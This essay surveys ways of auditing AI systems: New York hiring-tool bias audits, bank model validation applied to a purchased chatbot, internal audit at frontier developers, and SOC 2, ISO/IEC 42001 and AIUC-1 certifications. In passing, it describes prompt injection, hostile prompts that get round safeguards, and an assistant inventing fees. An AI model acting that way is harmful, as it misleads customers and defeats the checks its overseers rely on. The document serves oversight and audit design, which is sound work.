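A pass mark of 0.80 would have had problems of its own. Fred Oswald of Rice University described several in a public comment on DCWP's page for the draft rules, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022). An employer that selects 1.5 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of another breaks the four-fifths rule over a gap of half a percentage point, while one that selects 76 per cent and 95 per cent passes with a gap of 19 points. The rule can also give different answers for selection and rejection. In the example,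 the tool rejects 60 men and 72 women, so the women's rejection rate is 1.2 times the men's. That would pass a rule for rejection that allowed up to five-fourths, or 1.25, even though the same decisions fail the four-fifths rule for selection.

Liz O'Sullivan, whose company Parity sold audits of AI models, warned the department that a useless tool could look fair. A tool that chose applicants by tossing a coin would have an impact ratio close to 1.00 if enough people applied. She also pointed out that good results in one kind of job could hide bad ones in another. The rules on data make this easy because an audit may combine data from companies hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on such an audit if it has contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

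Suppose the employer in the example is an engineering firm, and a hospital uses the same tool. The tool selects 40 of the hospital's 100 male applicants and 52 of its 100 female applicants, so the hospital's impact ratio is 0.77, this time to the disadvantage of men. Neither employer would satisfy the four-fifths rule. But together they have selected 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so both could publish an impact ratio of 1.00 from their combined results.

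*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists other matters that the city left to auditors or standards bodies, including how the auditor gains access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The department doesn't approve auditors. It requires only that they be impartial, have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, and have no job with or financial interest in the employer or vendor. An employer can therefore look for a lenient auditor, which accountants call opinion shopping.

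### What it means to pass

A company that says its tool "passed" a New York bias audit may mean only that the auditor calculated the ratios. It may also mean that the auditor chose a threshold, probably four-fifths, and found every ratio above it, or that the tool met a longer list of conditions like those of Lam and colleagues. They note that a tool doesn't have to pass anything to comply with the law. They contrast this with audits of large online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act, in which the auditor must choose between "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative".

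Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, but financial auditors don't have one for profits either. If a company loses $50 million and reports the loss correctly, its auditor gives a clean opinion, and investors decide what to do about the loss. An auditor could likewise confirm the ratio under Local Law 144 and leave the public to judge it.

But this only works if the figures are comparable and readers can act on them. Accounting rules require a company to include all of the year's sales, but Local Law 144 lets an employer limit its data to one region or period, and the department asks only for an explanation in its guidance. An employer reporting a ratio of 0.90 may therefore have a larger disparity than one reporting 0.80. An investor who dislikes the accounts can sell the shares, but a job applicant who sees a ratio of 0.70 can do little except apply elsewhere. According to Consumer Reports' *New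 Research*, the organisation and its research partners concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

### How the law has worked

Those partners included researchers at Cornell University, and the full study is Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). In the study, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires and recorded what an applicant would experience. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 per cent).

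These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer is covered only if it relies on the tool alone, gives the tool more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's decision. A company that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight isn't covered, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says employers have "unfettered" discretion to decide whether they are. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues' title refers to this problem, which is more serious than the low count because outside checks can't resolve it.

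*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a study by Groves and colleagues that found 19 audits in the law's first six months. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 published reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024, but nobody knows how many audits there should have been.

The New York State Comptroller's office audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published its report in December 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the state auditors interviewed officials, read policies and complaint records, and made test calls to the city's 311 helpline. They also re-examined 32 companies whose published bias audits the department had already reviewed, and found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance where the department had found one. These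 cases involved the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results.

Careless review could explain much of the gap between the one and the 17 that two public bodies found in the same audits, so the gap may not mean that the law's requirements fail the reliability test. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 are also only potential violations, and some companies may account for more than one. All 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with posted audits, so the comparison did not cover employers that had posted nothing.

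The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Yet 75 per cent of the state auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer. The shortage of complaints is therefore poor evidence of compliance. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations that the state auditors had found. DLA Piper advises employers and Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so both have some interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but their accounts of the findings agree.

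### Auditing without accounting rules

AI has no rules that define when a hiring tool counts as fair, as accounting rules define when a sale counts as revenue. This is an obvious objection to borrowing from accountants. They can reply that they already give formal conclusions on many subjects outside the accounts, and that ISAE 3000 was written for that work. Security auditors, for instance, work from published criteria for controls, and accountants have a separate standard for examining companies' greenhouse gas statements.

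The history of sustainability reporting lends some support to both sides. Accountants could do the work without detailed rules, but ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from Kenya's institute of accountants, describes how a lack of specific guidance led to inconsistent practice and made reports harder to compare. The IAASB eventually wrote a new standard, ISSA 5000, for the subject. Emissions are easier to audit than fairness in one respect, because people who disagree about how to count them can still agree to measure them in tonnes.

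The objection is too strong for single-purpose tools. New York's definition of a selection rate is very much like an accounting rule, since two auditors with the same data should get the same figure. The city lacks a rule about which data to include, but it could write one without first settling what fairness means. An equivalent definition is much harder to see for a general-purpose model, where "selected" has no obvious counterpart.

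The Institute of Public Auditors in Germany (IDW) adapted ISAE 3000 to AI systems in general with IDW PS 861, a 2023 standard for voluntary audits separate from the audit of a company's accounts. The company describes its AI system and the measures by which it meets requirements for ethics and law, traceability, IT security and performance. The auditor reports on whether those measures are suitable and, if the audit covers it, whether they worked over a period. Readers need to know which kind of report they have, because an auditor could judge that a plan to check a hiring tool's selection rates every month is suitable even if the company had stopped following it.

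Like the criterion audit, this approach starts from the company's own account of its system. Its advantage is that the auditors belong to an established profession with rules on evidence and independence, and don't have to invent a procedure for each new law. But headings as broad as "ethics" and "performance" need specific criteria beneath them, and the company is likely to have a large say in choosing them. One vendor might promise an impact ratio of at least 0.80 for women, and another at least 0.90 for women, ethnic minorities and disabled applicants. Both could receive a favourable report, and a customer would have to read the two descriptions closely to discover that the second vendor had met a much harder test.

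## Bank model validation and internal audit applied to AI

Those vendors commission a report to reassure their customers. A bank has a more direct motive to check its own models, because it loses money when they are wrong. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much they could lose in a bad week. A sound model can do as much damage as a faulty one if staff use it for a purpose it doesn't suit.

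In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The bank's inquiry found that a new model for measuring the risk of these trades ran on spreadsheets, one of which divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the error probably made the trades look about half as volatile as they were. It helped hide how much risk the traders were taking, though it didn't cause the losses. The bank's model reviewers had approved the model without noticing the error.

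American banks already had guidance meant to prevent this. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. It called on banks to validate each model by having people who didn't build it test whether it is sound and fit for its use. Validators first assess the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its theory, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. They then monitor whether it keeps working as customers, products and markets change. Finally, they compare its predictions with what happened, a step called outcomes analysis.

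The OCC listed more specific checks under these headings in a handbook for its examiners. Monitoring includes process verification, in which staff check that the right data reach the model and that the calculations run as designed. JPMorgan's spreadsheets needed this check. Monitoring also includes benchmarking, which compares a model's results with another model's. Outcomes analysis includes back-testing, in which validators compare forecasts with actual results from a period the developers did not use to build the model.

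The Federal Reserve described the guiding principle of SR 11-7 as "effective challenge", in which objective, informed people criticise a model, identify its limits and get it changed. This requires incentives, competence and influence. Validators have poor incentives if their bonuses rise with every model that goes into use. They lack competence if they can't follow how the model works, and influence if the head of lending can ignore their findings without giving a reason.

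### The inventory and the questionnaire

Validators can only challenge models they know about, so banks keep an inventory. A typical entry gives the model's purpose, its owner, any limits on its use and the date of its last validation. The inventory also helps a bank find risks that several models share. If ten tools depend on the same purchased language model, a fault in it could affect all ten, even if each has passed its own validation.

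In August 2021 the OCC published *Model Risk Management*, a booklet that turned the guidance into instructions for its examiners. Nearly 20 pages of it were an internal control questionnaire that examiners use to find out what controls a bank has. BNH.AI, the law firm that tested FakeFinder for bias, recommended it to AI auditors as "an extraordinarily polished and complete audit checklist" in O'Reilly's *What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias*. The firm also thought that full bank-style model risk management was probably too "stuffy and resource-intensive" for companies that regulators don't require to use it.

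A checklist like this can save an AI auditor from inventing criteria for how a company manages its models, but the auditor still has to test the answers. If a lender says someone independent validates every new model, the auditor should pick some models, read their validation reports, and find out who wrote the reports and who employs the writers.

### What is in force

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The OCC (2026) rescinded its booklet, including the questionnaire, on the same day. Auditors can still borrow the questions, but they can't present them as the current expectations of American supervisors.

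The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies kept effective challenge and the three parts of validation but loosened the guidance. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

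The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. This is true of any single review, but reviewers who share a manager with a model's builders will probably find it harder to be rigorous.

In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions on a user's behalf) because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, including a credit score that uses machine learning. A chatbot would have fitted the guidance poorly even without the footnote, because the agencies define a model as a method that produces "quantitative estimates". According to KPMG (2026), the agencies planned to ask the public for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

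The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Its 16 components include a system's purpose, testing, suppliers and internal audit. Examiners are to give more weight to what would happen if a system failed than to how advanced it is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

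The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against this framework, and it created no new requirements, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out. Much of it describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, wording that Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls "largely permissive". An auditor could use the framework to decide what to look at, but someone would still have to write the audit criteria, because a bank that skips an optional step hasn't failed a requirement.

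Unlike the American footnote, British and Canadian guidance on models doesn't exclude generative AI. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later for banks allowed to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. One of its five principles concerns independent validation. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative output, so it can cover a system that writes text. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks, and it expressly counts AI and machine learning methods as models. A bank that runs the same assistant in London and New York might therefore have to validate it as a model in London, even though the American guidance on models wouldn't apply to it.

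### Validating a credit score

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a personal loan. According to its inventory entry, the model estimates the chance that an applicant will default within two years. This gives the validators a clear question to answer.

To assess conceptual soundness, validators read the developers' documents, ask why the developers chose each input and try to reproduce the model from the same data. With many credit scores, they would notice that the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so the model may be unreliable for applicants who resemble those it turned down.

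After two years, the validators can compare the predictions with the outcomes. Suppose that these are the results for 10,000 borrowers:

| Group | Borrowers | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 6,000 | 60 (1%) | 66 (1.1%) |
| Medium risk | 3,000 | 150 (5%) | 210 (7%) |
| High risk | 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 244 (24.4%) |
| All | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 520 (5.2%) |

The model ranked the groups correctly, but it predicted too few defaults in each. If the predictions were right and borrowers defaulted independently, the total would fall within about 40 of the predicted 400 roughly 95 per cent of the time. Chance alone would then be very unlikely to produce an excess of 120. But borrowers don't default independently, because a recession affects many of them together. The validators would therefore also check whether unemployment had risen. If it had, the bank might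 keep the model and raise its predicted rates. Otherwise, the validators would look for a fault in the model or its data.

During the two years it may take for poor results to appear, the validators can monitor whether new applicants still resemble the people in the original data, and can benchmark the model against a credit bureau's score. They may then recommend that the bank stop approving medium-risk applicants automatically. The head of lending, who would lose business, may object, and the bank's response would show how much influence its validators have.

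### Validating a purchased assistant

The same bank also offers customers an assistant that answers questions about their accounts, fees and loans. The bank bought access to a general-purpose model from an AI developer, wrote instructions for it and connected it to the bank's documents.

The bank can add the assistant to its inventory, but defining the assistant's purpose is harder. Mayer Brown reports the OCC's suggestion that banks set testable limits on what a system does. "Helps customers with their banking" would be too vague. A validator could test a rule that the assistant quotes fees only from the current price list and passes requests for investment advice to a member of staff. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may treat anything the assistant does outside its approved purpose as a control failure, even if the answer seems reasonable. The bank can therefore give a general-purpose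 model a specific purpose, which the auditors of RoBERTa could not do for a component with no particular user. Customers will still ask about other things, so the validators must check that the limits hold.

The usual test of conceptual soundness mostly fails because the bank didn't choose the model's training data and may never see them. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that suppliers of ordinary models may withhold code, data or methods, but still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand a purchased model's design and development data. A bank can press a small credit-score vendor for these details, but a frontier developer with millions of customers has less reason to provide them.

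The bank can still do part of the test, because it can examine what it built itself. Its validators can read the assistant's instructions, check which documents it uses and find out whether it can change a customer's account. An outdated price list, for example, would produce wrong answers however good the purchased model was. The validators can also benchmark the assistant by asking a rival model the same questions, though models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

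Comparing outcomes works for some of the assistant's answers but not others. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC specifically warns about invented statements on "fees, rates, account status, or policies". The bank already knows the right answers on these subjects. If the assistant tells a customer that an overdraft costs $15 when the listed price is $25, a validator can find the error the same day. Such answers are easier to check than the credit score, whose errors may take two years to appear.

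But when the assistant explains whether a longer loan would suit a family, the bank has no true outcome to compare with the explanation. Two experienced bankers might disagree, and the family might never learn how the other loan would have turned out. The bank may also miss plain errors. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that she can't dispute a charge, she may pay it without complaining, and the bank will have nothing to investigate. The assistant may also answer the same question differently on different days, so one correct answer doesn't show that the next customer will get one.

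Monitoring is difficult because the supplier can change the model. According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough for a system that changes through updates, new instructions or a supplier's modifications. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* advises banks to consider contract terms on audit rights and material changes. If the supplier gave notice of a change, the bank could rerun a fixed set of questions before customers used the new version. Otherwise, the validators might learn of the change only when the model gave strange answers.

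The OCC allows banks to adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to how fast a system changes and how much it relies on a third party, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It makes sense to review a model more often if it changes often. It is less clear why a model that nobody at the bank fully understands should get a less independent review. The OCC does say elsewhere that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation.

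Effective challenge is therefore only partly possible. The validators can persuade the bank to restrict or withdraw the assistant, but they have almost no influence over how the developer trains the model. Only people at the developer can question the training data and insist on a different test or a later release.

### The three lines

Many large companies divide risk management into three "lines", an arrangement promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. The first line is the teams responsible for the risks their own work creates, such as the lending department that uses the credit score. The second line oversees those teams, and in a bank it usually includes risk managers, compliance staff and model validators. The third line is internal audit, which is separate from the other two and reports to the board.

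Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, the role of internal auditors is to evaluate whether the bank manages its models rigorously and whether staff follow its policies. They generally do not repeat the validators' work. An internal auditor who examined the credit score would check that the validators had finished their review on time and find out what the head of lending did about it, but would have little reason to recount the 520 defaults. The auditor would also look for models that staff use but have never entered in the inventory, since the validators wouldn't know to examine them.

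At a frontier developer, the first line would be the researchers who train a model and the product teams that release it. The second would be a risk or safety team that sets limits and reviews evaluations. One team can easily end up in both lines. For example, a safety team is checking its own work if it designs a filter against requests for help with weapons and also decides whether the filter is good enough to allow a release. The internal team that companies promised under the White House Accord would have the same problem if it also monitored the models.

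### Internal audit at a frontier developer

A third line would add to the checks these companies already have, such as outside evaluations of their models and security certificates. But Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, see little evidence that anyone provides assurance on a developer's governance as a whole, or on whether it follows its own safety framework. They wrote in December 2025, before the accord. They also point to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risks, but does not specify who provides it.

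Gomez and colleagues group what an internal auditor could examine into three levels. At the model level, the auditor examines dangerous capabilities, the validity of evaluations and the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. At the system level, the auditor examines what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. The governance level covers who decides on a release, who can override that decision and what the board learns about it.

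Model-level audits give the most direct information about danger, but Gomez and colleagues expect them to cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest, because new models and new ways to evade safeguards keep appearing. They expect governance audits to last longest, since committees and reporting lines change less often. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they may overstate how long governance audits stay accurate. A release committee can keep the same members and rules for years while becoming less willing to delay a product, and an auditor who only checked that the committee still existed would miss this.

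The company must also decide who performs the audits. It can employ its own team, outsource the work, or appoint a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. An in-house team exposes fewer secrets to outsiders but has more trouble showing its independence. Gomez and colleagues favour the third option because the executive can control how much each specialist sees. It also suits a field where few people can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities is valid. But the arrangement is only as independent as the executive if the executive chooses both the specialists and what they may read.

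Annual audits, common in other fields, may be too infrequent for model-level work. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers issue a major release about every 110 days, so an annual audit could report on evaluations of a model that the developer has since replaced twice. Other options are quarterly audits, reviews after particular events, and continuous auditing, in which software checks records as they arrive. But more frequent audits take more time from the safety teams who produce the evidence. A developer could reasonably audit its governance once a year, its access controls twice, and its dangerous-capability evaluations before each major release.

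### Four kinds of information

Gomez and colleagues sort the information that internal auditors might need into four kinds: structural, procedural, operational and technical. Suppose a developer requires a safety committee to approve every model before release. Structural information, such as the policy and the organisation chart, would show the auditor that the committee exists and has the authority to refuse. Procedural information, such as internal reports and descriptions of controls, would show how a request is supposed to reach the committee.

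Both could be in order even if a team released a model without asking anyone. The auditor would be more likely to discover this from operational information, such as staff interviews and incident records. Technical information, including logs and code, would show whether the release system blocks an unapproved model or only displays a reminder that an engineer can dismiss. It would also let the auditor check whether each release was approved beforehand, without relying on anyone's memory.

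The evidence most useful to an auditor is often the most dangerous to share. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Detailed results from a test of the model's biological knowledge could also help someone who wants to cause harm. Each auditor with access to such material is another person a thief could deceive or bribe, with another account to break into.

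Gomez and colleagues list several ways to reduce this risk. Under tiered access, only some auditors see the most sensitive material. A company can also set up a clean room, a secure environment where auditors can examine material but not take it away, or limit how long they have access and how much they can retrieve. All of these measures could also restrict the audit. An auditor with two days in a clean room may have time to check the logs the company suggests, but not to follow up something odd in the others.

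Access and security conflict less in some audits than in others. To test the release rule, an auditor needs approval records and release logs but not the weights. Most governance questions can also be answered without the weights. Auditing the model itself is harder to do without access to secrets, because an auditor checking whether a dangerous-capability test was valid may need to run it, see the model's answers and know how the developer trained the model.

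### Access and independence

An internal auditor's main advantage is that internal audit is designed to have unrestricted access to a company's information. An internal auditor who hears about a June release, for example, can ask for the logs that afternoon. An outsider usually works within an agreement about which systems to examine and for how long. Companies can narrow this gap, and OpenAI has agreed to open some of its internal systems to its outside assessors. But a company can decline to renew such an agreement, and an outsider who visits for a month may not know about the June release.

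Internal auditors are in a weaker position when they find something the company doesn't want to hear. The company pays their salaries, and many may own shares that would fall in value if a release were late. Reporting to the board helps, particularly if the board, rather than the chief executive, appoints the head of internal audit and only the board can dismiss them. It helps less if the board does what the founder wants. Jonas Schuett argued in 2024 for internal audit at these companies, but Gomez and colleagues cite his warning that real independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving firms run by their founders.

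Even when internal audit gives the board good assurance, it can give the public almost none, because the reports seldom leave the company. A developer about to release its main product has much more to lose by publishing an audit report than IQT Labs had with a prototype. If the board reads about the June release and does nothing, customers and regulators may never find out.

Financial auditors can combine the two. International auditing standards allow them to use a company's internal audit work after they have assessed whether the internal auditors are objective, competent and systematic. The outside auditors must also repeat some of the work and remain responsible for their own opinion. At a frontier developer, the internal team could check the release logs throughout the year, and an outside auditor could choose several releases and retrace each approval. The outside auditor would still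 need access to the original logs, because a summary from the internal team could leave out the release in June.

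## Security attestations and certificates applied to AI

An AI developer's customers can't ask for its release logs, and a company with thousands of customers couldn't let each of them send an auditor. Cloud computing firms had this problem long before AI developers did. They usually pay for one outside examination of their security and show the result to every customer who asks. The result can be a SOC 2 report from an accountant or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from a certification body. AI companies now buy both, along with newer versions written for AI.

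### How a SOC 2 examination works

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) reports. A company's managers first choose the service that the report will cover. They describe its software, staff, data and controls, and sign a statement that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The managers also decide which of these five subjects to include. ANS, a British IT company, limited its report to security (ANS, 2024).

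An accountant from an independent firm then examines the controls and gives an opinion with reasonable assurance. For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date, as TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)* explains. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A Type 2 report lists the controls, the test applied to each, and any exceptions, or cases where a control didn't work as described.

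A SOC 2 report without an accountant's signed opinion is only the company's account of itself. In Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, an auditor at the American accounting firm describes a client who had received a "SOC 2" from a supplier. It contained a system description, a list of controls and a statement from management that the criteria were met. The supplier had written all of it, and no accountant had signed it.

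### Testing one control

One of the Trust Services Criteria requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its software and data, but the company decides how. An AI developer's control might be that every model change is tested and approved before release. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the auditor would read the release policy, look at how the release system enforces it, and perhaps follow one change from start to finish. A Type 2 report for January to June requires evidence that staff followed the policy throughout.

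The auditor therefore needs a list of every model change in those six months. The list should come from the release logs, because the approval records would omit any change that a team released without approval.

The auditor and the company must also agree on what counts as a model change. New weights count, but new instructions for the model, a looser safety filter, or a switch to a cheaper model at busy times can alter the system's answers just as much. If the company counts only new weights, its list of changes might have six entries instead of 120.

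Suppose it has 120, and the auditor picks 25. (Whether 25 is enough to find a rare failure is a statistical question.) For each change, the auditor finds the records of the test, the approval and the release, and compares the dates. The auditor also checks that the person who approved the change had the authority to do so and hadn't made the change. These are four of the 25:

| Change | Tested | Approved | Released | Exception? |
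|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | 3 March | 4 March | 5 March | No |
| Looser safety filter | No record | 10 April | 11 April | Yes |
| New instructions | 6 May | 8 May | 7 May | Yes |
| New model version | 14 June | 15 June | 16 June | No |

The filter is an exception because nobody can show that it was tested, and the new instructions are an exception because they were approved a day late. Whether an event counts as an exception depends on the company's own policy. If the policy allowed staff to approve urgent changes within two days of release, and the instructions were urgent, their approval would not be an exception.

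The auditor would report two exceptions in 25, and the company could add an explanation. The auditor would then judge whether other controls made up for the failures. If they didn't, the auditor would qualify the opinion, which means naming the criterion the company failed to meet. A report can contain several exceptions and still have a favourable opinion, so a careful buyer reads the test results as well.

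The last change in the table is the most worrying. Suppose that in the test on 14 June, the new model complied with a fifth of the prompts written to get around its safeguards, and the head of product read the result and approved the release anyway. The auditor would have no exception to report, because the model was tested and someone with authority approved it, both before the release. The looser filter, by contrast, may have done no harm.

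Even if staff had followed the release procedure for all 25 changes, the auditor would not know whether the tests covered the right dangers, whether the results were good enough, or whether the model behaves with customers as it did in the tests.

The company could strengthen the control by adding a limit, such as no release if the model complies with more than 1 per cent of the harmful requests in a named test. The June release would then be an exception, and the auditor could find it as easily as a late approval. But the company would still have chosen the test and the limit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should be able to set the measures and criteria themselves instead of only confirming that a company followed its own. That would prevent a company from choosing an easy test, though few accountants would know how to choose a suitably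 hard one.

### ISO/IEC 27001 certificates

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its security risks. The organisation decides which parts of its business the system covers, assesses the risks to them and chooses controls. It must compare its choices with the 93 controls in an annex to the 2022 edition and justify any it leaves out. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct the causes of any failures.

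The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) co-publishes the standard but doesn't certify anyone. Companies hire a certification body, and a national accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States, checks that the certification body is competent. The certification auditor first reads the company's documents to check whether it has a documented management system. On a second visit, the auditor interviews staff and examines records to check whether they follow it. The company must correct any serious failure before it can receive a certificate. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

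If this auditor found the same late approval in May, they would instead check whether the company had noticed the problem itself, found out why it happened and stopped it from happening again, as it should under the standard. A company that had done so might keep its certificate without difficulty, but one that had never noticed the problem would have a weakness in its management system.

A certificate also gives the buyer much less information than a SOC 2 report. It typically names the organisation, the standard and the scope in a page or two. It doesn't list the controls the auditor tested or the failures the auditor found.

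### Standards for AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The company sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and makes improvements. The main addition is a required assessment of how the company's AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, whereas a security standard mostly covers harm to the organisation and its information. An annex lists controls for areas such as data quality, the stages of system development and what the company tells users.

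ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how often a model may fail. When checking the release control, a certification auditor could ask whether the developer had considered who might be hurt by a model that complies with a fifth of hostile prompts. If it had, and had recorded its reasons and accepted the risk under its own rules, the release could still conform to the standard.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. The additions include what auditors must know about AI. ANAB had already granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an American accounting firm that certifies AI companies. Schellman says it was the first firm to get one. If a certificate was issued before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, a buyer can't assume that the certifier met the newer requirements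 when it did the audit.

### Control catalogues from Germany and the United States

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) took an approach closer to SOC 2. Its AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4) is for cloud services that use machine learning. An auditor reports under ISAE 3000 on either the design of the controls or how they worked over a period. AIC4 builds on the BSI's general cloud security catalogue, so a provider also has to address ordinary security.

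AIC4 addresses a model's behaviour more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Its criteria cover performance, data quality, bias, explainability and robustness, including resistance to inputs an attacker has designed to fool a model. However, the provider largely decides what performance is good enough for its service. The BSI published AIC4 in February 2021, before researchers had described prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. An auditor of a modern assistant would have to add criteria for prompt injection.

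The AICPA is revising SOC 2 to cover attacks on AI systems. According to arc42's *SOC 2*, the current criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA last revised their explanatory notes, called "points of focus", in 2022. Umesh reports that a draft from October 2026 adds points of focus on subjects including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, training data poisoning and automated decisions. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it adopts the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier.

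A company can meet a criterion without addressing every point of focus beneath it. The draft would therefore lead an auditor to ask about prompt manipulation, but wouldn't make resistance to it a condition for a favourable report.

The AICPA has also proposed changes to how managers must describe their systems in SOC 2 reports (O'Bannon, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). In February and March 2026, it published drafts of new attestation standards, which govern how accountants do this work (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed attestation changes*, 2026). A SOC 2 report from 2028 may therefore differ from today's in the requirements the company must meet, what it must disclose and how the accountant tests it.

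The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American federal agency, is writing "control overlays" for AI, which adapt its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses: assistants based on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security at AI developers. NIST had hoped to issue a first public draft in late 2025. By 20 October 2026, when it renamed the project to match the administration's term for AI, the project page listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI.

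Even when finished, the overlays won't produce certificates. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like, so an auditor could use an overlay as criteria only after a company had committed to a particular set of controls. Because the overlays are about protecting information and systems, they could help an auditor examine whether a thief could copy a developer's weights, but would be much less useful for judging whether the model gives dangerous advice.

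### AIUC-1 and tests of agents

AIUC-1 is the only one of these schemes built around attacks on the product itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas, including safety, security and reliability.

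An outside audit firm reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs (Sensiba, 2026). AIUC itself tries thousands of hostile prompts on the agent, decides whether to issue the certificate, and repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. Because AIUC tests what the agent does, it would have a good chance of noticing a model that complied with a fifth of such prompts, whoever had approved it. A buyer would still need to know how many attacks the agent failed to resist and which of those failures AIUC accepted.

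AIUC also accredits the audit firms, whereas an outside accreditation body checks firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman (2026) became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February. Sensiba gained full accreditation in November after a "witness audit", in which AIUC watched it examine Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. This is a reasonable way to judge a firm's competence, but AIUC wants enough auditors for its scheme to grow, and no outside body checks its accreditation decisions.

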